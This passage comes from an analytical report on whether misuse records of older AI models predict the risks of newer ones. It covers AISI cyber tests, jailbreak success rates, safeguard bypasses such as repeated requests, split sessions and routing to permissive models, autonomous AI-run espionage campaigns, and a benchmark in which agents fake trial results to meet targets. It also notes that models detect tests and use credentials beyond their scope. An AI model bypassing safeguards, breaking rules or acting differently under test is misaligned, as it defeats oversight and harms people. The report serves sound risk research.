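The Zero Energy results have serious limits as evidence about misuse. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, no human team defended the network, and a set-up error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools or a human guide might improve the results.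 Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. On that view, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the Astra models' successes.

### A trend estimate that expired

If capability grew at a known pace, one could discount old records accordingly. AISI has tried to measure that pace for cyber tasks by estimating the longest task, in human working time, that the best models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its internal estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and in May AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

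Revising the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 raises the implied growth in task length from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. If the hazard rate grew as fast as task length, then under the shelf-life formula for pooled records, even an endless clean record would be equivalent to at most 6.8 months of present exposure, down from 11.5.

The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. This check shows only that the trend did not depend on any one earlier model. It could not show whether later models would follow the trend, and the next two did not.

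AISI was also running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. The longest task in its set takes a human expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. To keep results comparable, AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length. In a separate study, AISI found that raising such limits changes the measured rate of progress at the frontier, so any measured doubling time depends partly on the limit testers set.

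Progress in 2026 also outpaced AISI's later forecasts, although the institute kept revising them upwards, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. In December AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. That reasonably describes the past year, but it is an uncertain guide to the next because AISI's earlier estimates became outdated so quickly.

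### Threshold decisions in 2026

Developers use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level for cybersecurity and a Critical level above it. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. In August, it said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra, and in September it named Astra as the first model at that level. According to the announcement, as quoted by OODA Loop, the Critical level "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release".

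OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Either ability would change what attackers could attempt, so past misuse of High models is a poor guide to attacks that depend on it.

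The record of High models was also short, since the first Critical model launched only seven months after the first High one. Seven months without a serious event would put an upper bound of about five a year on the rate of such events from High models, but it would put no bound on attacks that only a Critical model makes possible.

The dates of such decisions are imprecise. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High partly as a precaution, and it spent several weeks in August unsure about Astra. A label therefore marks when a company judged that it had to act, which may be earlier or later than when an attacker could have noticed the difference.

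Anthropic made the opposite decisions on chemical and biological weapons. Its first threshold, CB-1, covers help with making known weapons, and its second, CB-2, covers help with novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the more restricted versions of its Mythos models.

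Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are about as good a case for pooling misuse evidence as the public record offers. They have similar abilities in biology, fall on the same side of the threshold and have the same kind of safeguards. A finding of no biological misuse of Fable 5.1 would be nearly as informative about Opus 5.5, though it would cover only a few weeks.

In November, Anthropic also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2. In a test described in its system card, teams of experts worked with the model for 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5 about seven weeks earlier. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what number would have changed it. He expects some model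 eventually to bring a step change and is not convinced that this method will catch it in advance. If he is right, a series of below-threshold decisions, like a series of years without incident, may not warn of that change.

### How fast the evidence ages

Three measures can indicate how quickly misuse evidence from an older model becomes outdated: how fast capability doubles, how long a model stays the strongest, and how long others take to release a similar model without the same controls.

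METR, a non-profit, estimates how long a software task AI models can complete. AISI calculates from METR's results since late 2024 that this length doubles every 4.2 months, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI's own February estimate for cyber tasks was close to this, which makes a doubling time of four to five months more credible for computer work in that period. If the length doubles every four months, evidence from a year ago comes from models that could complete tasks only an eighth as long. These figures do not apply directly to biology, where no one has measured a doubling time in the same way and hands-on steps may limit the risk.

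The median model that reaches the top of Epoch AI's general index stays there for about seven weeks. Seven weeks without a misuse event give an upper bound of about 22 events a year, so a typical leading model's own record rules out very little by the time it loses its place. Many attacks would also take longer than seven weeks to prepare. The record can still be useful after the model loses first place, because the index rises by 14 or 15 points a year, or about two points in seven weeks, and a successor two points better may have nearly the same hazard rate. Seven weeks is therefore better read as how often the leading model changes than as how long its record stays relevant.

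Once open-weight models catch up with a closed model, the conditions under which its developer recorded misuse no longer hold. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI found that the leading open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months.

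People can run an open model without its developer's monitoring or account bans. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models, and that repeating a request a few times was enough to get past the occasional refusals. The open models were also much cheaper. A long run that cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the 32-step network. Once an open model matches a closed model's ability, the closed model's clean record under monitoring therefore no longer applies to every model at that level. The open model's own record is also harder to interpret, because no developer sees most of its use and a lack of reported misuse may only mean that nobody was looking.

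Claude Opus 4.6 shows how these measures can be used together. Anthropic released it in February 2026. Mythos Preview did much better in AISI's tests in April, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrower cyber tasks in June. If the four-month doubling had continued, the best models by December could have handled tasks nearly six times as long as Opus 4.6 could. A clean misuse record for Opus 4.6 would have covered the strongest available cyber abilities for about two months, and cyber abilities at its own level under Anthropic's supervision for about four.

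AISI warns that its estimate of how far open models lag covers only cyber abilities and doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. If the lag holds, open models would reach the level of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that British officials also think this could happen in 2027.

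### Safeguards also change

Better safeguards can offset a model's greater abilities. OpenAI reports that in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's refusals, the refusal rate rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra.

These figures allow a rough estimate of r. Suppose an attack works only if the model agrees to help and then succeeds at a task like one of Irregular's hard challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol would let through 41% of attempts and succeed at 17% of those, for an overall rate of 7.0%. GPT-6 Astra would let through 8.5% and succeed at 39%, for an overall rate of 3.3%, making it about half as dangerous as Sol. But if each attacker could try ten times to get past the refusals, and the tries were independent, at least one would get through 99.5% of the time with Sol and 59% of the time with Astra. Astra would then be about 1.4 times as dangerous.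 For a target like Zero Energy, which Sol never broke into, no finite improvement in refusals could offset the difference in capability.

This calculation leaves out account bans and monitoring, which should matter most against persistent attackers. It also combines two tests not designed to be used together. Still, it suggests that for one release in 2026, r could have been below 1 for casual attackers, modestly above 1 for persistent ones, and very large for those with difficult targets.

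Independent testers find large differences between models released at almost the same time. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful abilities, runs each new release through attacks on its safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt to get help with a chemical or biological weapon will succeed:

| Model | Date of results | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
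| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17, 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18, 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In its November competition, in which members of the public attacked 24 models, the rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This is a 38-fold difference among models available in the same month, so similar release dates don't imply similar safeguards. Repeated attempts narrow the differences here too. With fifty independent attempts, someone seeking biological help would get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 77% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 96%.

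Jailbreaks became harder to find in AISI's testing over the two years to December 2025, which supports some optimism. However, Transformer reports that AISI still found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it tested. AISI thought differences between systems usually came from how much effort each company had put into its defences.

Safeguards can also change after a model is released. Two months after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The aim was to stop blocking harmless work, and the model still refused requests on riskier subjects such as virology. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking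 behavior*, 2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the earlier misuse evidence still applies, but testing that claim requires attacks on the new filters, because the earlier evidence concerns the stricter ones.

Safeguards are sometimes off during the period a misuse record covers. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Contractors are a selected group, so we can learn little from their conversations about what the public would do without the filters. But the gap shows that outsiders can't assume a company's stated safeguards covered all use of its models.

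A newer model can be safer against one kind of misuse and less safe against another. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 handled multi-turn conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on those about surveillance and influence operations. In tests without its extra production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious computer-security requests least often of the models Anthropic compared.

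### Nine model families compared

A model's own conduct may also worsen between versions. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave models 40 simulated office tasks in which the easiest way to meet a target was to break a rule. In one, a model had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial when only 30 were eligible, and it could fake the other patients' test results. No user asked for anything harmful, so the study measures misbehaviour rather than misuse. The study is useful here because Li and colleagues ran the same tasks on older and newer models from nine families.

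The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four. OpenAI's GPT went from 6.3% with version 5.1 to 21.2% with version 5.5, and xAI's Grok went from 40.0% to 62.8%. Google's Gemini Pro improved from 55.6% to 43.8%, and Claude Opus from 1.3% to 0%. Only the rises in GPT and Grok were clearly larger than chance would explain, though in three of the families that improved, including Gemini Pro, the violations also became clearly less severe. These results are evidence against assuming that a new model is at least as safe as its predecessor, but they don't show that new models are usually less safe. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 40 tasks, but with so few tasks, it could still fail in almost 9% of such situations.

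Results from other tests are also mixed. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Anthropic measured how often its models used passwords or files outside the area they were supposed to work in. Help Net Security reports that the rate fell from 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. AISI, by contrast, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, although in OpenAI's own tests it refused far more harmful requests.

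Some of the improvement in such tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

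## Misuse observed on deployed models from 2019 to 2026

Developers' misuse reports describe what detected attackers did with deployed models, whereas laboratory tests measure what a model could do for an attacker. The reports go back to 2019, which is long enough to check roughly how well misuse of one generation of models predicts misuse of the next. We can take the misuse a developer had seen by a given date, ask what someone would have predicted from it about the next generation, and compare that with what happened.

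### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, from 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 1.5 billion. It wanted time between releases to study the risks and benefits as the models grew, according to its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI was deliberately using one model's record to judge the next, and in August it said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the largest one.

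In November, OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code for this and no actual cases. By the formula used earlier, three months without a case are still consistent with up to about 12 events a year, so this record alone was weak support for the release. OpenAI also had a comparison of the models from researchers at Cornell University, who had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The score rose from 6.07 to 6.72 between the 355-million and 774-million versions, but only to 6.91 with the largest. OpenAI said this small last increase made it more inclined to release the largest version.

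The same announcement shows that a model with no known misuse can still be capable of harm. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. Extremists could have done the same, but as far as OpenAI could tell, they hadn't.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers assessed the threat of misuse using GPT-2's record. They had monitored forums where people discuss malware, disinformation and computer fraud, and found a good deal of talk about misuse after GPT-2's first release, but fewer experiments and no successful deployments since. The talk tended to follow press coverage. Because state-backed groups don't plan in public, the researchers also consulted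 professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in the operations that might benefit from language models.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, concluded that the threat from low- and mid-skill attackers was "not immediate", but that significant improvements in reliability could change this. It gave the example of a disinformation bot that makes sense 99% of the time but still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. This caveat has proved much more useful for judging later models than the lack of successful misuse at the time, because anyone could test those models for reliability.

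OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political propaganda and malware, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of GPT-3's answers to hinder long propaganda articles, but a pilot study showed that such limits had little effect on policy violations.

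So GPT-2's record was a fair guide to how severe GPT-3's misuse would be, but a poor guide to what kind. The case counts, zero for GPT-2 and hundreds for GPT-3, aren't directly comparable because OpenAI looked for misuse in different ways. Anyone could download GPT-2 and run it privately, so OpenAI had to look for misuse on forums. GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's own servers, where staff could watch how people used it. Some of the rise must be real, because GPT-3 was far better at writing, but nobody can work out the risk ratio from these reports.

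### Limited help in 2024 and early 2025

People who call AI's help to attackers modest usually have in mind reports from the GPT-4 period. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described how five state-linked groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI said the groups' activity was consistent with earlier tests, in which GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for cyberattacks beyond those of public tools without AI. Microsoft said the joint research had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely. In January 2025, Google reported that state-backed users of its Gemini model were more productive but had not yet developed novel capabilities.

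These findings concerned particular models at particular dates, and nothing later has shown them wrong. They also covered only misuse the companies had noticed. The spam operation AkiraBot used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write messages that it posted to tens of thousands of websites. It ran for four months before the security firm SentinelOne told OpenAI, which then revoked the account, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*. Spam leaves traces all over the web, so a less visible operation could presumably have lasted longer.

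The January 2025 finding was out of date before the end of the year. In November 2025, Google reported that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were using malware that queries a language model while it runs, though some of that malware was still experimental. Anthropic disclosed a more serious case that month.

### GTG-1002 and its imitators

Anthropic had detected the operation in mid-September 2025, less than eight months after Google's report. It attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the attack a "fundamental shift". AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, says that Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation.

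*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how one group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. The group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a computer set up for security testing and connected it to open-source hacking tools. Claude executed the commands, interpreted the results and chose the next step.

GTG-1002 was unremarkable by the usual measures. Its campaign used 30 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods, about as many as dozens of attackers whom Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk. Several low-risk attackers used more. But GTG-1002 had built software that moved from one step to the next without a person in between. An analyst who had tracked the number of techniques in earlier reports would have had no warning of this campaign.

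It isn't clear how much of the break came from better models and how much from the attackers' software. Better models must have mattered, since the software was worth building only if Claude could get many consecutive steps right. But the software mattered too, and attackers can add such software to a model long after its release.

GTG-1002 turned out to be a good predictor of what followed. Ten months later, in its September 2026 report, Anthropic said that the group's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Public frameworks such as PentAGI now supply much of the necessary software to anyone who downloads them. The cases vary a good deal:

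- **Russian espionage.** A group with apparent links to Russian state intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents watched for security products that detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until nothing did.
- **Extortion.** Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.
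- **Students.** A Chinese-speaking team, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month.
- **A lone activist.** One French-speaking person went after 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, using stolen access keys to run the models, and got inside at least 14.

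Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It also says the attacks rely on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and that none depended on an entirely novel technique. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results, and a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

The 2024 record would have helped defenders predict quite well which methods they would face in 2026, as Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on ordinary defences would suggest, but not how many people could use those methods at once, which is what matters for the hazard rate. The cases are also the ones Anthropic considered most notable, so "every class" means only every class among the attackers it chose to investigate.

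### A year of banned accounts

Guru and colleagues' data are closer to a statistical series. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and how much damage followed or could have followed. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

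If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, the difference is far too large to be chance. But Guru and colleagues selected accounts that had enough detail to classify, and they say better detection may have contributed to the increase. If the mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have to have become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the others, to produce this increase. That would be a big improvement for six months, so better detection probably doesn't explain all of the rise, though it could explain a good part of it.

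Attackers' requests also changed. The typical attacker used 16 techniques in both halves, but requests for help with building tools fell by 12% and with phishing by 8.6%. Requests for help with looking up accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and with automated data theft by 6.2%, and attackers do both of these after they have broken in. The same pattern could also appear if Anthropic had become better at detecting this later activity.

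The study's main weakness for pooling is that it splits the accounts by date, not by model. Anthropic sold several generations over those twelve months, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6, and at any time a banned user might have been using any model then available. The study therefore shows that the hazard from the whole population of attackers and models rose, but not whether an attacker on Opus 4.6 was more dangerous than the same attacker would have been on Sonnet 3.7. The score also includes the model's contribution, so a user who made identical requests of a better model could get a higher rating.

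Only 54 of these 832 attackers used a model for the hardest part of a break-in, lateral movement, which is getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. If lateral movement becomes common, the old scores will be of little use for judging the typical attacker.

### Influence operations

OpenAI worried most about propaganda in 2019, and the early record on it has held up surprisingly well. In September 2026, Anthropic described nine influence operations. The largest commercial one ran about 70 fake news websites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic examined drew little observable response from real readers.

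Anthropic found the same for most of the content it examined in the other operations, some of which it stopped before they could find an audience. Content reached the most real people where state media distributed it by radio, satellite and television. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian-run operation used Claude to write material that a local radio station broadcast every day.

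This fits the earlier example of a chain with one step that no model can help with. Models have become much better at writing since GPT-2, but poor writing was seldom what stopped propagandists from being believed or even noticed. Evidence that campaigns failed for lack of an audience therefore still applies to models that write better. It might not apply to a model that could build an audience by itself, and Anthropic can't see much of what happens after the content leaves its platform.

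For fraud, earlier evidence was a partial guide to later misuse. In 2025 Anthropic found someone selling other scammers a tool that wrote dating-app messages. In April 2026 it found a studio with more than 20 dating apps, where Claude played over 4,700 invented people and talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio used no new method of misuse. Someone who knew about the 2025 case could have guessed what kind of fraud would follow, but hardly its scale.

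### "Well below the threshold"

The biology section of the September 2026 report contains the most direct statement about old and new records. Anthropic says tests of its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, clearly showed them to be "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It therefore gave them lighter safeguards, which mostly kept novices away from information about known weapons. It says the evidence for today's models is no longer certain and "we cannot make that same assurance" about them.

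If Anthropic is right that its 2025 models could not give experts important help, the absence of expert-led biological attacks using those models is almost no evidence about 2026 models. The absence of attacks by novices is some evidence, because Claude Opus 4 came close to Anthropic's threshold for novice uplift in the planning trial described earlier. The safeguards against novices make that evidence harder to interpret.

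Anthropic declined to assume that its older models' record applied to its newer ones. It had based its earlier assurance on capability tests, and when those tests stopped being conclusive, it withdrew the assurance without waiting for an incident. This caution doesn't show that the newer models have crossed the threshold. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor ruled out the danger, and it says its biology cases are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

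### Why there were no Fable or Mythos cases

Only one case of misuse in the September 2026 report involved Anthropic's strongest models. It was a case of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation can be legitimate, but Anthropic is referring here to secret copying on an industrial scale. The developer involved appears to be Zhipu, a Chinese company that targeted Fable's cyber skills. There are four possible explanations for so little misuse of the strongest models, and they have very different implications for the next model.

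Zhipu's behaviour is the best evidence that strong safeguards explain Fable's record. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on Fable after the model's cyber safeguards thwarted its attempts. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic's account of their motives is hard to check from outside, but it is specific. If this explanation is right, Fable's record applies only to models with equally good safeguards.

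The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fable 5 came out in June, so it was available for less than three of those nine months. Even if no misuse had been found in that time, the upper bound on its rate would be about 13 events a year. Detection also takes time, and a Fable 5 campaign that started in June and went unnoticed for as long as AkiraBot did would have come to light in October, after the report appeared.

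Restricted access explains nearly all of Mythos's record, since Anthropic doesn't offer the model to the general public. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in the process, but never gained access. Restricted access can't explain Fable's record, because Fable is sold to the general public.

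**Undetected use.** For cyberattacks, Anthropic says it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Across all kinds of misuse, it says only that none of the cases in its report involved them, and the report covers the most notable cases, not all of them. Misuse may also go undetected because some users reach Claude through services with zero data retention, which don't keep the content of exchanges, and others use stolen keys, which make their activity appear to come from an innocent customer.

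A fifth possible explanation is that attackers didn't need Fable. The students and the extortionists made substantial progress with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, and someone with a working method has little reason to switch to a model with closer monitoring. Fable's record would then reflect how useful the older models were to attackers.

Of these explanations, short exposure is the only one we can accept without trusting Anthropic's account, and it is enough to make the record weak evidence either way. Safeguards probably did contribute for cyber skills. The report can't show what would have happened if Fable had been on sale for two years with determined people trying to misuse it, which is the comparison an optimist would want.

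### Records that mix generations

The five biology cases in the September 2026 report show why keeping a separate record for each model isn't simple. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the people involved meant harm. They were working scientists whose research could have served medicine as well as weapons. But they were using Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and several took steps to hide what they were doing.

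One of them spent weeks working on bird flu with Claude and exchanged thousands of messages with it. Anthropic says all of the work took place on two of its weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of research. The user worked with Claude Sonnet 4, then with Haiku 4.5 after the company retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical. The record of Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, therefore includes a user's behaviour in 2026 because classifiers on a newer model had blocked the work.

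Counting misuse cases by model can badly distort a comparison between models, because people blocked by one model's safeguards may switch to another. Suppose ten researchers want help with something dangerous and all prefer the new model. Its safeguards block eight of them, who use the old model instead. The count would then be two cases for the new model and eight for the old, even though all ten wanted the new one. The count also can't be used to predict whether, if the developer retired the old model, the eight would give up, find a way around the new model's safeguards or go to a competitor.

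In another case, a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, sent requests to a rival company's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and then added a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had described the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

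Anthropic's safeguards worked in that Claude didn't answer the scientists' requests, so Anthropic's record shows no help given. Any help the scientists got came from another company's model, and that company may not have been monitoring for misuse. If each developer cites only its own record, every record could be accurate and still omit the same misuse.

By contrast, Claude Opus 5 drafted a grant application for research on a family of viruses related to smallpox, in about an hour, for a customer of an unauthorised reseller. The classifiers didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. In the two remaining cases, on venoms and toxins, the classifiers let most of the work through by design, because they were meant to stop novices from making known weapons and these users were specialists studying new compounds. Each of the five cases therefore involves a different combination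 of model, user and safeguard, so a total count would mean little.

Distillation also mixes model generations. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to train its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning. Google had published a tracker of such copying earlier in the year. Anthropic's research suggests that a copy can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges hardly touch on those subjects, and that it doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. As with open-weight models that catch up with closed ones, the original's record under monitoring therefore doesn't apply to the copy.

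### What passive observation cannot separate

The number of misuse cases a developer publishes depends on how many people attempt misuse, how many get past the safeguards, how many of those the developer catches, and how many of the caught cases it describes. Only the last number is public. The table uses invented figures to show four ways a new model could have 20 published cases when an old model had 10.

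| | Attempts | Users who got harmful help | Caught | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| New model, more attackers | 2,000 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| New model, better detection | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| New model, more openness | 1,000 | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| New model, better safeguards and much better detection | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 20 |

Published cases double in all four scenarios. The number of people who got harmful help doubles in the first, stays the same in the second and third, and halves in the fourth. The table doesn't account for capability. A hundred people who get help from a stronger model may do far more damage than the same number helped by a weaker one, so the hazard rate could rise in all four scenarios.

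The effects of model capability and of adoption by attackers are especially hard to separate. GTG-1002's methods may have spread because newer models made them easier, or because attackers heard about them and someone put the software online. The reports can't show which, because the models improved and the attackers learned over the same months. If the methods spread mostly because attackers heard about them, attackers would eventually have misused the older models in the same way, and those models' early records understated the danger from the start.

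Misuse records are also most likely to miss the people most able to cause a catastrophe, because skilled users hide their purpose or split the work into innocent-looking pieces. Someone who announces a wish to hurt people is easy to catch and, as Anthropic points out, is probably not very sophisticated. When an Iranian hacker made openly malicious requests, the model refused nine times out of ten, but its safeguards worked less consistently once the hacker split the work across smaller sessions.

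Developers lose track of misuse when it moves to systems they don't control. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs on the service's own computers with other models, so the ban did not shut it down, even though a misuse record would treat the case as closed.

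Companies also choose what to publish. A company might want to show that its detection works, that its newest model is safe or that its foreign competitors cheat, and a report like Anthropic's can serve all three purposes. NDTV noted that the September report came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over the risks of AI. It also quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, on how uncomfortable it is for companies to decide by themselves what counts as safe behaviour. None of this makes the cases false, and Anthropic published plenty that reflects badly on its own safeguards, but outsiders can't tell what it left out.

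As with capability tests, these problems weaken a positive finding less than a negative one. GTG-1002 showed that a model can support largely autonomous espionage, even if the search that found it was biased. The 2024 reports that found little misuse couldn't show that models were incapable of this.

Developers could make their records much easier to compare. Anthropic mentions that it recently searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. This search is more useful for prediction than the five detailed cases because it covers a fixed period and a defined group of users. If Anthropic repeated it for every generation, broke the results down by model and reported how many requests its safeguards had blocked, changes in the numbers would start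 to be informative, though they would still leave out scientists who had already switched to another developer's model.

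## Forecasts and models of how risk changes with capability

Researchers can't estimate the risk ratio r from two records with no incidents, and counts of smaller crimes may give the wrong value for a large attack. They can instead ask people for a conditional forecast, which is the probability of some harm assuming that AI models have reached a named level of ability. Dividing it by the forecast made without that assumption gives a value of r. This is one of the few ways to estimate r for harms that AI has never helped to cause.

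### A fivefold rise in biological risk

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, researchers in 2025 asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The superforecasters were generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two. Both groups also considered 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some level of ability by early 2026.

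The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. If an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting experiments, the median rose to 1.5%. Some of the other abilities raised it about as much, and the superforecasters' answers were much like the experts'.

These two figures imply that r is 5. With four years without an event on models below that level and three months without one on a model above it, the bound 3/(t + T/r) is 3/(0.25 + 0.8), or about 2.9 events a year.

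This bound is about 190 times the experts' estimate of 1.5% a year for the more dangerous world. Lowering the bound to 1.5% would take 200 years without an event. The ratio can't be checked against the record either, so the figure of 5 rests entirely on the experts' judgement.

The fivefold ratio (r) between the 1.5% and 0.3% forecasts may be too low for AI misuse alone. The 0.3% baseline already includes the chance that AI would reach the ability in question. An expert who put that chance at 10% would be implying a risk of 0.17% without the ability, and an r of 9. Epidemics unrelated to AI also lower the ratio. If they made up 0.1 percentage points of both figures, r for the remainder would be 7. However, the experts assumed AI had the ability in early 2026 and forecast risk for 2028, so the 1.5% includes two further years of progress. A model that only just matches the virologists may therefore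 be less than five times as dangerous as one that just falls short.

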